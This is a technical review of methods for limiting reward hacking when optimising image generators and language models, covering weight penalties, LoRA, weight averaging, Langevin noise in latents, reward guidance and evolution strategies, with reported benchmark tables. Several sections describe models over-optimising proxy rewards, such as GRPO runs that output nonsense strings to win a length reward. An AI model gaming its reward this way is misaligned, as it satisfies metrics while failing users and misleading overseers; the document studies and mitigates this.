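Diff-Instruct++ applies the reward to clean images but the KL penalty to noisy ones. Adding the same noise to two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them, and the noise hides fine texture before overall composition. A generator can therefore change fine texture to raise its reward with little increase in the penalty.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward*, identify this kind of mismatch as a reason why earlier methods often raised the reward at the expense of image fidelity. They start from the reward-tilted distribution of clean pictures and work out what it becomes when noise is added. At noise level t, its density is proportional to

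p_ref,t(xₜ) · E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ],

where the average runs over the clean pictures x₀ that could have produced xₜ under the reference model. The reward now enters at every noise level, as a correction to the reference model's gradient, and the best possible generator is the same as under an ordinary KL penalty on clean pictures. To estimate the correction, the method denoises xₜ in a few steps and differentiates the reward of the result. Wu and colleagues report a better trade-off across their measures than existing one-step versions of the image model SDXL. A one-step generator with 6 billion parameters also beat its 50-step teacher on measures of human preference, though these are close to what the method trains for.

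Other methods also constrain the pictures rather than the weights. In *David and Goliath*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with one based on the gradients of the two log-densities, and report substantially better performance. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) keeps the KL divergence and the extra diffusion model, but trains the generator to match its teacher before adding the reward. *DualHeads* (2026) targets the same reward-tilted distribution with two classifier objectives, and needs only sample pictures from the reference distribution and a reward score for each.

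### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Luo and colleagues compared R0 with Diff-Instruct++ and with *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (RG-LCM), which adds a reward to a distillation loss. They retrained both methods. Weijian Luo is also an author of *Reward-Instruct*, which is some reassurance that the team implemented Diff-Instruct++ properly. They also compared R0 with Hyper-SD, a published four-step model. The base model takes 25 steps.

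The main measure of realism was the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). Computing it involves passing real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network, fitting a Gaussian to each set of outputs and measuring the distance between the two Gaussians. A lower FID means the generated pictures, as a set, are more like the real ones.

| Model | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | FID |
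|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.19 | 0.81 | 34.28 | 5.87 | 29.11 |
| Hyper-SD | 30.24 | 0.90 | 31.49 | 5.78 | 30.32 |
| RG-LCM | 31.44 | 0.67 | 29.14 | 6.12 | 52.01 |
| Diff-Instruct++ | 31.83 | 0.72 | 29.22 | 6.09 | 55.52 |
| R0 | 33.70 | 1.22 | 32.13 | 6.11 | 33.79 |
| R0+ | 34.37 | 1.27 | 32.97 | 6.20 | 37.53 |

R0 has a higher HPS and a much lower FID than the two retrained methods. Less training cannot explain the lower FID, because R0 also raised HPS, the proxy, by more. R0 gained 3.51 points of HPS over the base model while its FID rose by 4.7, whereas Diff-Instruct++ gained 1.64 points while its FID rose by 26.4.

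The comparison does not show that the weight penalty caused the difference in results. R0 also uses random η-sampling, gradient normalisation and several rewards, and the comparison gives only one result for each rival method. A stronger KL penalty might have given Diff-Instruct++ a better balance between HPS and FID.

Most of the other scores are weak evidence about whether a model is reward hacking. Luo and colleagues included HPS, ImageReward and the CLIP score in the training reward. The aesthetic score is nearly the same for R0 and the two retrained methods, and Hong and colleagues found that a score of this kind often gave higher values to pictures with obvious defects. For the remaining score, FID, Luo and colleagues regard R0's result as comparable to the base model's and take it as proof that R0 does not suffer from artefacts. That conclusion is too strong, because FID summarises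 thousands of pictures and can miss a defect that affects only some of them. FID can also rise after a harmless change of style, because the real pictures in this test are everyday photographs.

The step from R0 to R0+ looks more like the usual pattern of over-optimisation. R0's FID rose by about 1.3 points for each point of HPS it gained over the base model. R0+ scored 0.67 points higher than R0 on HPS, but its FID was 3.74 points higher, or about 5.6 points for each extra point of HPS. These are two versions of the method, not two stages of one run, but they suggest that more effective optimisation can make the pictures less realistic despite the weight penalty. On a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, R0 raised HPS from 31.37 to 34.04 and FID from 28.72 to 31.97. The published comparison includes no other reward-trained method on that model.

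Yan and colleagues offer a better design for such a test. They compared methods at the same aesthetic score and also across a range of scores. Their own method, SGPO, was largely robust below an aesthetic score of 7 and began to degrade above that. Similar curves for R0, with and without the weight penalty, would show whether the penalty changes how much quality the generator loses at a given reward.

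### How much the weight penalty contributed

Luo and colleagues tested the weight penalty by removing it. They report that without it the generator easily converges to an undesirable distribution, even with several rewards, and they call the penalty indispensable. Their evidence is a set of pictures generated from the same initial noise with and without the penalty. The pictures support the claim that something has to restrain this training, but they do not show whether an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised run would have been just as good, or what happens at other penalty strengths.

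There is a theoretical reason to suspect that early stopping would do much the same. Suppose the reward falls away from its peak like a parabola with curvature h in some direction. After n steps of size a, plain gradient ascent from θ₀ has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ah)ⁿ of the distance to the peak, which is close to 1 − e^(−ahn) for small steps. With an L2-SP penalty of strength λ, training eventually settles at a fraction h/(h + 2λ). If the developer chooses n so that 1/(an) = 2λ, the two results are similar:

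| Curvature h | Covered by early stopping | Covered with L2-SP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2λ | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 2λ | 63% | 50% |
| 20λ | almost 100% | 91% |

Both methods limit movement in flat directions and allow most of the movement in steep ones. The penalty is more convenient because the weights stay near the compromise however long training continues. But the developer still has to choose λ, which is no easier than choosing when to stop. Real training doesn't follow this analysis exactly, especially with Reward-Instruct's normalised gradients, so only an experiment could settle the question.

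The penalty was not enough by itself either. When Luo and colleagues trained on HPS, ImageReward or the CLIP score alone, without random η-sampling, each gave poor, over-saturated pictures. Training on all three together gave pictures of reasonable quality. They argue that pictures that satisfy several reward models tend to be better behaved than those that satisfy only one. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar effect with a different training method. A generator trained only on GenEval produced the requested objects in simplified scenes, often with no background, and adding HPS as a second reward brought back richer scenes. The evidence here is also pictures. In both cases the improvement came from a better proxy rather than a tighter limit on the generator.

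*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) goes further than any weight penalty by freezing the generator's weights and changing only the noise it receives, partly because fine-tuning the weights without proper regularisation can lead to reward hacking. Freezing the weights doesn't rule out reward hacking, though. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, best-of-n sampling over-optimised the proxy without changing any weights.

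### Weight decay and LoRA in language models

Ordinary weight decay is common in language model training but does very little to limit how far the weights move. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) used AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a weight decay of 0.01. Each step so configured shrinks a weight by one part in 100 million, and 1,000 steps shrink it by 0.001%. For a weight of 0.02, the decay at each step is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while a typical Adam update can be as large as 10⁻⁶. To stop hacking, the researchers instead used a large model to find hacking patterns during training and added penalties for them (20 for clinical counselling).

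Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits which changes to the weights are possible. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a scaling constant. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but at rank 128, LoRA trains only about 1 million numbers for it. B usually starts at zero, so training begins at the pretrained model. LoRA restricts the directions in which W can move but not the distance, because the entries of A and B can grow. Unlike weight decay on W, weight decay on A and B shrinks the added product toward zero and so pulls the model back toward its pretrained weights, as L2-SP does.

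*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) tested LoRA with and without a KL penalty. The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on demonstrations and trained it with PPO, changing about 0.2% of its parameters. Removing the KL penalty did not harm performance on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that uses language models to compare answers. Replacing it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence improved performance. This divergence is the average of the trained and starting models' KL divergences from an equal mixture of the two. It cannot exceed ln(2), or 0.69 nats, which limits the penalty on a very unusual token. The results suggest that a KL penalty may be less necessary with LoRA. They do not show that LoRA prevents reward hacking, because the runs may have been too short for an unpenalised model to over-optimise.

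Other evidence shows that models trained with LoRA can still hack their reward. *Countdown-Code* used rank-128 LoRA on all the linear layers of its 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. It measured reward hacking in one of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two coding benchmarks outside the training task. The hacking fell as the researchers increased a penalty in the reward. They trained all the weights of their smaller models, so the experiment does not compare LoRA with full training at the same model size. In image generators, training only LoRA weights to follow a reward's gradient can still substantially reduce the variety of the images.

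### Averaging with the initial weights

A developer can also train freely and move part of the way back afterwards. The averaged weights are

θ₀ + a(θ − θ₀),

where θ is the trained weights and a is between 0 and 1. *WARP*, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, includes this step. It trains several policies with a KL penalty, merges their weights and then averages the result with the initial weights. Because it keeps the KL penalty during training, it does not test averaging as a replacement.

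If training has reached the top of a parabola-shaped reward peak, moving halfway back to the starting point keeps 75% of the gain in proxy reward. It also reduces the KL divergence to about 25% of its former value, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the distance. Stopping early may achieve the same result, since plain gradient ascent passes through the halfway point on its way to the peak when the reward has the same curvature in every direction.

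When the curvature varies, an L2-SP penalty barely restrains movement toward a sharp peak, while averaging with a = 0.5 undoes half of the movement in every direction. Averaging is therefore more likely than the penalty to move the model off a narrow peak that exists only because of an error in the proxy.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, compared averaging with several other methods, including a penalty on distance from the initial weights. Averaging gave the best trade-off between reward and the loss of earlier skills. However, the study measured forgetting, and a model can keep its earlier skills while exploiting a faulty reward.

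No published experiment appears to have compared a tuned L2-SP penalty with a tuned KL penalty on the same generator and reward, measuring true reward at equal proxy reward. Language model developers have had little reason to run one because, as Lambert notes, a KL penalty is simple for them to implement. A KL penalty is much harder to implement for few-step image generators, so a penalty on the weights is more attractive there.

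## Langevin noise in the latent input of an image generator

ORIGEN, the method of Min and colleagues, adds Langevin noise to the latent, the random input of a one-step generator. Unlike Reward-Instruct, it doesn't change the generator's weights. It updates the latent about 50 times for each image. With enough updates, it samples latents from the reward-tilted distribution. The Gaussian prior also matches the generator's training here, because developers train such generators on latents drawn from a standard Gaussian.

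### Gradient ascent and the Langevin update

ORIGEN makes the objects in a picture face a requested direction. Its proxy reward uses two existing networks. GroundingDINO finds each object named in the prompt, and OrientAnything estimates a probability for every one-degree angle the object might face. The reward is the negative KL divergence between these probabilities and a narrow bell curve around the requested angle, averaged over the objects, so its maximum is zero. Because the generator needs only one step, ORIGEN can always score a clean picture and compute the reward's gradient with respect to the latent.

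Plain gradient ascent on the latent x is

x ← x + η∇R(x).

ORIGEN uses

x ← √(1 − γ)·x + γη∇R(x) + √γ·ε.

The first term shrinks the latent toward zero, the centre of the prior, much as weight decay shrinks weights. The second moves it toward higher reward. The third adds fresh Gaussian noise ε, scaled to variance γ. With no reward, latent entries with variance 1 still have variance (1 − γ) + γ = 1 after the update, so the shrinking and the noise together preserve the prior exactly at any step size.

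The setting η equals 1/(2β), where β is the strength of a KL penalty on the distribution of latents. Min and colleagues used η = 0.8, which gives β = 0.625, so one extra unit of reward multiplies a latent's probability by about five. They set γ to 0.3 for pictures of one object and 0.2 for pictures of several. An optional refinement, time rescaling, takes larger steps where the reward is low and smaller steps where it is high, with a correction that keeps the target distribution unchanged.

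### Why the noise matters in high dimensions

*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) gives the size of a latent in SDXL-Turbo, a one-step generator, as 16,384 entries. The square of each entry averages 1, so the squared length of the latent averages 16,384 and the length is close to 128. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, and more than 99% of latents are between 126 and 130 long. FLUX-Schnell, the generator in ORIGEN, has latents with 65,536 entries and a typical length of 256.

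The most probable latent is still zero, where the Gaussian density is e^8,192 times higher than at length 128. Random draws never land near zero because there is so little volume there. At length 64, the density is e^6,144 times higher than at 128, but the volume is about e^11,356 times smaller, which more than cancels the higher density.

An L2 penalty reflects the density but not the volume, so on its own it pulls latents toward zero. If ORIGEN kept its shrinking term but dropped the noise, then at γ = 0.3 and with no reward, a latent of length 128 would shrink to 107 after one update and about 22 after ten. The generator was never trained on latents that short, so there is no reason to expect good images from them. With the noise, the average squared length stays at 0.7 × 16,384 + 0.3 × 16,384 = 16,384.

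*ReNO* (2024) deals with the problem without noise. The method runs 10 to 50 steps of gradient ascent on the latent of a one-step generator, using reward models such as ImageReward. It also rewards the latent for having a likely length, according to the density

p(r) ∝ r^(N−1)·exp(−r²/2),

where r is the length and N the number of entries. The factor r^(N−1) accounts for the volume. The density peaks at r² = N − 1, so the penalty pulls toward the typical length instead of toward zero.

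However, length is a weak test of whether a latent is typical. A latent whose 16,384 entries all equal 1 has a length of exactly 128, but no random draw looks like it. Min and colleagues add that ReNO still climbs to individual peaks of a combined objective, including peaks where the reward is not very high. In their two-dimensional example, the Langevin latents matched the reward-tilted distribution, but ReNO's did not.

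### ORIGEN compared with ReNO

Min and colleagues gave both methods the same generator, the same reward and 50 evaluations per picture. They tested 1,000 combinations of prompt and direction with one object and 371 with several objects. Accuracy is the share of objects within 22.5° of the requested direction. The VQA score measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Method | One object: accuracy | CLIP | VQA | PickScore | Several objects: accuracy | CLIP | VQA | PickScore |
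|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNO | 0.796 | 0.247 | 0.663 | 0.212 | 0.478 | 0.277 | 0.756 | 0.223 |
| ORIGEN without time rescaling | 0.854 | 0.265 | 0.732 | 0.224 | 0.679 | 0.287 | 0.804 | 0.225 |
| ORIGEN | 0.871 | 0.265 | 0.735 | 0.224 | 0.692 | 0.287 | 0.807 | 0.225 |

ORIGEN was more accurate than ReNO and also did better on three scores that neither method optimised, which is better evidence than a higher reward alone. The benefit of time rescaling is less certain, because a difference of 0.017 on 1,000 pictures could easily be due to chance.

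The accuracy figures cannot show whether either method hacked the reward, because OrientAnything both supplied the reward and evaluated the results. An image that it wrongly scored as correct would have counted as a success. The noise also raised the proxy reward, which one would not expect a constraint to do. Min and colleagues attribute ReNO's lower accuracy to local maxima. If they are right, the noise helped mainly by making the search more effective.

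The ORIGEN study asked people to judge the pictures, but only against two older methods trained on synthetic images. Of the 100 people recruited, 55 passed the attention checks, and they chose ORIGEN's pictures 58% of the time. The study left out ReNO because ORIGEN had already beaten it on the automatic measures, so participants never compared pictures made with and without the noise.

Another test compared ORIGEN with ordinary FLUX-Schnell on front, left and right views, with the direction written into FLUX-Schnell's prompt. ORIGEN raised accuracy from 0.312 to 0.824, but quality fell slightly, with the CLIP score dropping from 0.268 to 0.262 and PickScore from 0.230 to 0.220.

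ORIGEN's pictures also probably don't come from the reward-tilted distribution. The proof covers continuous-time updates that run forever, whereas ORIGEN takes 50 fairly large steps and then returns the best-scoring latent it found. Selecting the best-scoring latent favours high rewards more than a random sample would.

ORIGEN struggled to produce objects facing away from the viewer until the researchers added "facing back" to the prompt, which is a more direct sign that its updates may not have reached their target distribution. The bell curve in the reward has a standard deviation of 20°, so a confident prediction that an object faces opposite to the requested direction should score about −30 or lower. When a back view is requested, the tilted distribution at β = 0.625 would then multiply the odds of a back view over a front view by more than 10²⁰. Updates that had reached this target would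 routinely produce back views, unless the generator itself draws them extraordinarily rarely. Min and colleagues suggest that the latents for such views occupy a very sparse region, which local moves would have difficulty finding.

### Testing the methods on a second reward

*Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (Chang and Ye, 2026) checked ReNO and ORIGEN for reward hacking by optimising latents for either ImageReward or PickScore and using the other as a held-out measure. Each cell below gives the optimised score and then the held-out score, with PickScore on a scale 100 times larger than in the previous table. DMD2 is another fast generator, and ZeNOVA is the paper's own method.

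| Method | SDXL-Turbo, ImageReward optimised | SDXL-Turbo, PickScore optimised | DMD2, ImageReward optimised | DMD2, PickScore optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 1.05 / 22.88 | 21.54 / 0.53 | 0.57 / 21.43 | 20.45 / 0.34 |
| Best of many random latents | 1.69 / 23.28 | 23.19 / 0.89 | 1.65 / 22.17 | 22.05 / 0.89 |
| ReNO | 1.74 / 22.96 | 25.10 / 0.78 | 1.38 / 20.99 | 23.40 / 0.54 |
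| ORIGEN | 1.82 / 21.18 | 24.23 / 0.93 | 1.27 / 19.70 | 21.86 / 0.25 |
| ZeNOVA | 1.81 / 23.36 | 23.46 / 1.03 | 1.77 / 22.40 | 22.64 / 0.92 |

In three of the four tests, ORIGEN's held-out score ended below the original generator's. When optimising ImageReward on SDXL-Turbo, it had the highest optimised score and the lowest held-out score, the usual sign of reward hacking. An aesthetic score also fell, from 6.03 to 5.16. ORIGEN beat ReNO on the held-out measure only when optimising PickScore on SDXL-Turbo.

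ReNO and ORIGEN ran for 400 updates on ImageReward and 800 on PickScore, much longer than the runs of Min and colleagues. A longer run should bring Langevin updates closer to their target distribution, so the target itself may have caused the hacking. Chang and Ye list a setting equivalent to β = 0.001 for these rewards and give no separate value for ORIGEN. If ORIGEN used it, an advantage of 0.01 in reward multiplied a latent's probability by e^10, or about 22,000. The target would then have consisted almost entirely of top-scoring latents, including hacks, and accurate sampling would have reproduced them. Steps that were too large for such a strong reward could also have caused the hacking. Langevin noise did not prevent hacking at these settings, though a weaker reward term might have given a different result.

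Choosing the best of many random latents beat ReNO on the held-out score in all four tests and beat ORIGEN in three. Every candidate latent is an ordinary draw from the prior.

### Separate updates for length and direction

ZeNOVA had the best held-out score in every test. It doesn't need the reward's gradient, so it also works with rewards that have no gradient, such as object counts. At each step it scores a few nearby latents (16 in these tests, including a few for random jumps) and moves toward those that scored well. A direction estimated from so few samples in thousands of dimensions is mostly random error. When Chang and Ye used such estimates in ordinary Langevin updates, the latents often drifted away from the typical length and the pictures collapsed.

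ZeNOVA therefore updates the length r separately:

r ← r + a[(N − 1)/r − r + g/β] + √(2a)·ξ,

where a is the step size, g is the slope of the reward along the latent's own direction and ξ is one Gaussian random number. The first two terms in the brackets are the gradient of ReNO's length term, and they cancel at r² = N − 1. A second Langevin update rotates the latent without changing its length, so errors in the estimated direction cannot stretch it.

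The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the latent's length, so the prior does not penalise rotation. Only the noise keeps the direction from converging on the one with the highest reward. This helps to explain how a latent of normal length can still produce a reward-hacked image.

In the first test, ZeNOVA's held-out PickScore was 2.2 points higher than ORIGEN's, although the two methods reached almost the same ImageReward (1.81 and 1.82), so stopping earlier does not explain the advantage. When PickScore was the proxy, ReNO reached a higher score on it than ZeNOVA, and stopping ReNO sooner might have closed some of the gap on the held-out reward. ZeNOVA also averages the reward over nearby latents, at first over a wide area and later over a small one. Averaging flattens narrow peaks, which could explain why ZeNOVA hacked the reward less, but the experiments do not isolate this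 effect. The held-out test is also imperfect, because both rewards predict human preferences and so may share some errors.

*Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had introduced a simpler method, ZeNO, a few months earlier. ZeNO uses the scores of nearby latents to make a Langevin-like update to the latent, then rescales it to length √N. Without the rescaling, latents gradually drifted from their typical length and PickScore was 23.01 instead of 23.43. The amount of noise mattered more. The optimised aesthetic score reached 6.00 at γ = 0.01 but stayed near 4.6 at γ = 0.05 and above.

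Kim and colleagues mainly reported the rewards they optimised, which provide little evidence about hacking. They also measured variety, which dipped at first and then levelled off. In their tests, ORIGEN sometimes failed to raise the reward it was optimising. On HPSv3 it scored 9.57, compared with 9.80 for the original generator and 14.19 for ZeNO. This suggests that ORIGEN's settings do not transfer easily to other rewards.

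*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) trains a network to correct the latent in advance, which avoids a separate search for each picture. It tracks held-out quality and the variety of pictures for each prompt throughout training, and reports "no evident reward hacking".

### Keeping latents typical without noise

Hwang and Sung get similar control without random updates. A latent can have the right length and still contain a pattern, such as the outline of a letter, so they use a Fourier transform to split it into frequencies. In random noise, no frequency dominates. Their method divides the frequencies into blocks of 16 and requires the sum of the magnitudes and the sum of their squares in each block to equal the values expected of Gaussian noise. At every step, it replaces the reward gradient and the latent each with the nearest vector that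 meets these conditions. This changes ordinary noise very little. In a million random latents, the cosine similarity before and after was never below 0.988.

The method, called gradient preconditioning, was tested on FLUX-Schnell with the aesthetic score as the proxy reward. The comparison includes only runs in which the held-out PickScore did not fall.

| Method | Updates | Aesthetic score | Held-out PickScore |
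|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0 | 5.99 | 0.219 |
| ReNO | 200 | 7.06 | 0.219 |
| Gradient preconditioning | 60 | 7.12 | 0.220 |
| Gradient preconditioning | 200 | 8.91 | 0.220 |

The new method raised the proxy much further than ReNO did at the same held-out score, and it did not reduce the variety of the pictures, so noise is not the only way to keep latents typical. But nearly three extra points of aesthetic score brought almost no gain in PickScore. The pictures apparently got no worse, but there is little sign that people would like them better.

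### Reward guidance over many steps

Generators that remove noise in many steps often use reward guidance instead, which nudges each unfinished picture toward a higher reward without changing the weights. To sample from the reward-tilted distribution, the nudge must follow the gradient of log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ], the correction Wu and colleagues derived for noisy pictures. Nobody can compute this average over possible finished pictures exactly for a real generator, so most software estimates it from a few samples, sometimes only one. Methods for one-step generators avoid the problem because each latent produces one picture.

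Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, prove that the approximation distorts the result even in very simple cases. Suppose the finished output is one number y with a Gaussian distribution of variance s², and the reward is −(y − a)², which is highest at y = a. The exact tilted distribution moves the mean part of the way to a and narrows the spread. Guidance with one sample per step does both to excess:

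| s²/β | Exact: share of the distance to a | Exact: variance left | One sample: share of the distance to a | One sample: variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 72% | 37% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 108% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% | 126% | 0.2% |

In the last two rows, the mean overshoots the point of highest reward. The benefit of more samples grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 samples to 10,000 only doubles this upper bound.

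Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking within a single mode, or cluster of outputs. The reward in their proof contains no errors, so this is not hacking in the usual sense. They prove that common guidance concentrates the outputs much more than the chosen β implies. With a faulty reward, that concentration would also make hacking worse.

Approximate guidance can also fail to choose between clusters. Suppose two clusters are equally likely, and the reward is constant within each but higher in one. Exact tilting favours the better cluster, but approximate guidance has no slope to follow within either, so half of its outputs stay in the worse one however many samples it uses. Adding best-of-n sampling finds the better cluster with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. ZeNOVA's random jumps serve a similar purpose. It sometimes proposes a completely new latent and always accepts it if the reward is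 higher.

Dandapanthula and Boffi correct the excess within a cluster by weakening the guidance while the finished picture is still uncertain. They divide the guidance strength by 1 + 2v/β, where v is the variance of the finished picture given the unfinished one. As v falls to zero, the guidance returns to full strength. The correction is exact for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and adds no computation. For real pictures, developers have to tune the assumed variance by hand.

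One experiment on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image model, rewarded pictures for being blue. Ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while the weakened version kept the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue. In another example, with ImageReward as the reward, the prompt asked for a scene split above and below ground. Ordinary guidance did not produce the split, but the weakened version did. The evidence from FLUX.1-dev consists mostly of selected pictures like these, without held-out scores over a large set of prompts.

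## Random noise in the weights of a language model

A language model has no latent to perturb, so any injected noise has to go into its outputs or its billions of weights. The best-tested way to add noise to all the weights is evolution strategies (ES), an old family of search algorithms that need only a score for each model they try.

### Searching with perturbed copies

To make one ES update, the software creates N copies of the model and adds Gaussian noise σεᵢ to every weight of copy i. Here σ is the noise scale and εᵢ is a list of standard Gaussian numbers, one per weight. The software scores each copy on the task and converts the scores into z-scores Zᵢ by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then discards the copies and moves the original weights:

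θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where α is the step size. Copies that scored above average pull the weights toward them, and the others push the weights away.

On average, this update climbs the smoothed reward F_σ(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)], which is the reward averaged over nearby weights. The perturbed weights w follow a Gaussian centred on θ, so moving θ changes only the density of that Gaussian. The gradient of the log-density with respect to θ is (w − θ)/σ², or ε/σ. Therefore

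∇F_σ(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)·ε]/σ.

Subtracting the mean score leaves this average unchanged because ε averages zero, and dividing by the standard deviation changes only the length of the step.

Averaging over noise of width σ flattens narrow peaks. In one direction, a bell-shaped peak of width w keeps a fraction w/√(w² + σ²) of its height, which is about 10% if w is a tenth of σ. The fractions multiply across directions, so even wide peaks can lose most of their height. A peak ten times wider than the noise keeps 99.5% of its height in one direction, but only 0.7% if it has that width in 1,000 directions.

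### How much noise stays in the weights

A Langevin update leaves its noise in the weights. Evolution strategies (ES) also leaves noise unless each update averages over enough perturbed copies of the model for the random parts to cancel, and with 30 copies they cancel poorly. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) shows that ES is a random walk in directions that do not affect the reward. After T updates of a model with d weights, with step size α and N copies per update, the expected squared distance from the start is about α²Td/N. For the paper's 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, with α = 0.00075, N = 30 and T = 100, the formula gives a distance of about 87 units, and the measured distance was 87.28. GRPO moved the same model by 1.00.

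ES therefore resembles a Langevin sampler without a prior, since nothing pulls the weights back toward the pretrained model. Matching its noise and average update to the Langevin formula gives β = ασ_R/(2Nσ), where σ_R is the standard deviation of the copies' scores, so β changes whenever σ_R does. With N = 30 and α set to half of σ, as in most of these experiments, β is σ_R/120. A difference of σ_R in smoothed reward would then multiply the target density by e¹²⁰.

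### The experiment on short answers

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, September 2025) reported the first successful use of ES on all the weights of billion-parameter language models. It used 30 copies, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each copy gave its most likely answer instead of a random sample, so differences in score came only from the weights. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, ES beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 66.8% with ES, compared with 55.1% with the better of PPO and GRPO.

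The evidence on reward hacking comes from a different task. Qiu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for how close its answers were in length to the shortest correct answer, so a meaningless string of the right length would earn full reward. They trained on two prompts, tested on eight others and repeated each setting four times.

| Method | Setting | Reward | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
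| GRPO | β = 0, some runs hacked | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO | β = 0.01, some runs hacked | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. Qiu and colleagues ran ES without a KL penalty and saw no hacking. ES also reached similar rewards at a lower KL.

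This evidence is encouraging but thin. The averages leave out the models that hacked, which may be why GRPO's KL looks lower without a penalty than with one. The comparison also uses KL as a stand-in for preserved ability and doesn't report how many of the short answers were correct. A model could stay at a KL of 0.3 nats and still give some wrong answers of the right length.

The difference between GRPO and ES may also come from how they generate answers, rather than from smoothing. GRPO samples its answers token by token, so it can produce a strange symbol by chance, receive a high reward and reinforce it. An ES copy produces that symbol only if the symbol has become its most likely choice. Qiu and colleagues mention this difference alongside their argument about smoothing. Running ES with sampled answers would help separate the two explanations.

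### Later comparisons with GRPO

The main follow-up studies in 2026 tested accuracy and forgetting on tasks with checkable answers. None of them repeated the reward hacking test.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, did not reproduce ES's large lead over GRPO. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% for ES and at most 14.8% for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% for ES and 56.4% for GRPO, and GRPO also won six of their seven other comparisons. Differences in how well each team set up GRPO probably explain much of the original gap. Abdi and colleagues also found that ES kept damaging the model after its Countdown accuracy had stopped improving. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by about 10% from its best level under ES but stayed stable under GRPO.

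Hoy and colleagues found that the low KL was "not universal". After training on Countdown, the ES model had moved 0.21 nats on that task and the GRPO model 0.38. But ES changed behaviour on unrelated tasks more than GRPO did. In the median run, training on mathematics shifted the answers to chemistry questions by 0.31 nats with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. After training on four tasks in a row, ES had lowered the score on MMLU from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO had raised it to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, however, ES raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

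*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that ES necessarily causes forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models but mostly kept their performance on other tasks. They suggest that the forgetting Abdi and colleagues saw was overfitting to a small training set. ES also preserved more variety than GRPO. After training on grade-school mathematics, GRPO gave better single answers on average, but ES was more likely to produce at least one correct answer in 32 attempts.

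Abdi and colleagues blame the forgetting on ES's large weight changes, but results from the other two studies suggest that distance in weights is a poor guide to behaviour. After the first task, an L2-SP penalty of any given strength would have been about 7,600 times larger for Hoy and colleagues' ES model than for their GRPO model, although the ES model had the lower KL on that task. Ba and colleagues also reset most of the changed weights to their original values, starting with the smallest changes, and lost little accuracy.

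### Does noise favour honest solutions?

Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies (ES) are less prone to reward hacking because they optimise a distribution of models rather than a single one, and a hacked solution usually has few other good solutions near it. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that ES estimates the gradient of the expected reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, so it should learn the same hacks. Another pointed out that if one copy of the model in a thousand finds a hack with an enormous reward, the update still moves toward that copy.

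The first objection is exact only as σ approaches zero, but it still has some support at the noise scales used in practice. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) tested the same 300 random directions at different distances from a partly trained model. Directions that scored well at a small distance usually scored relatively well at a larger one too, although the correlation weakened as the gap between the distances grew. Hoy and colleagues averaged the weights of their ES and GRPO models in various proportions and found no drop in accuracy between the two, so both methods had apparently reached the same broad region. These experiments used accurate rewards, however, so they don't show what would happen if an honest region and a hacked one were separate.

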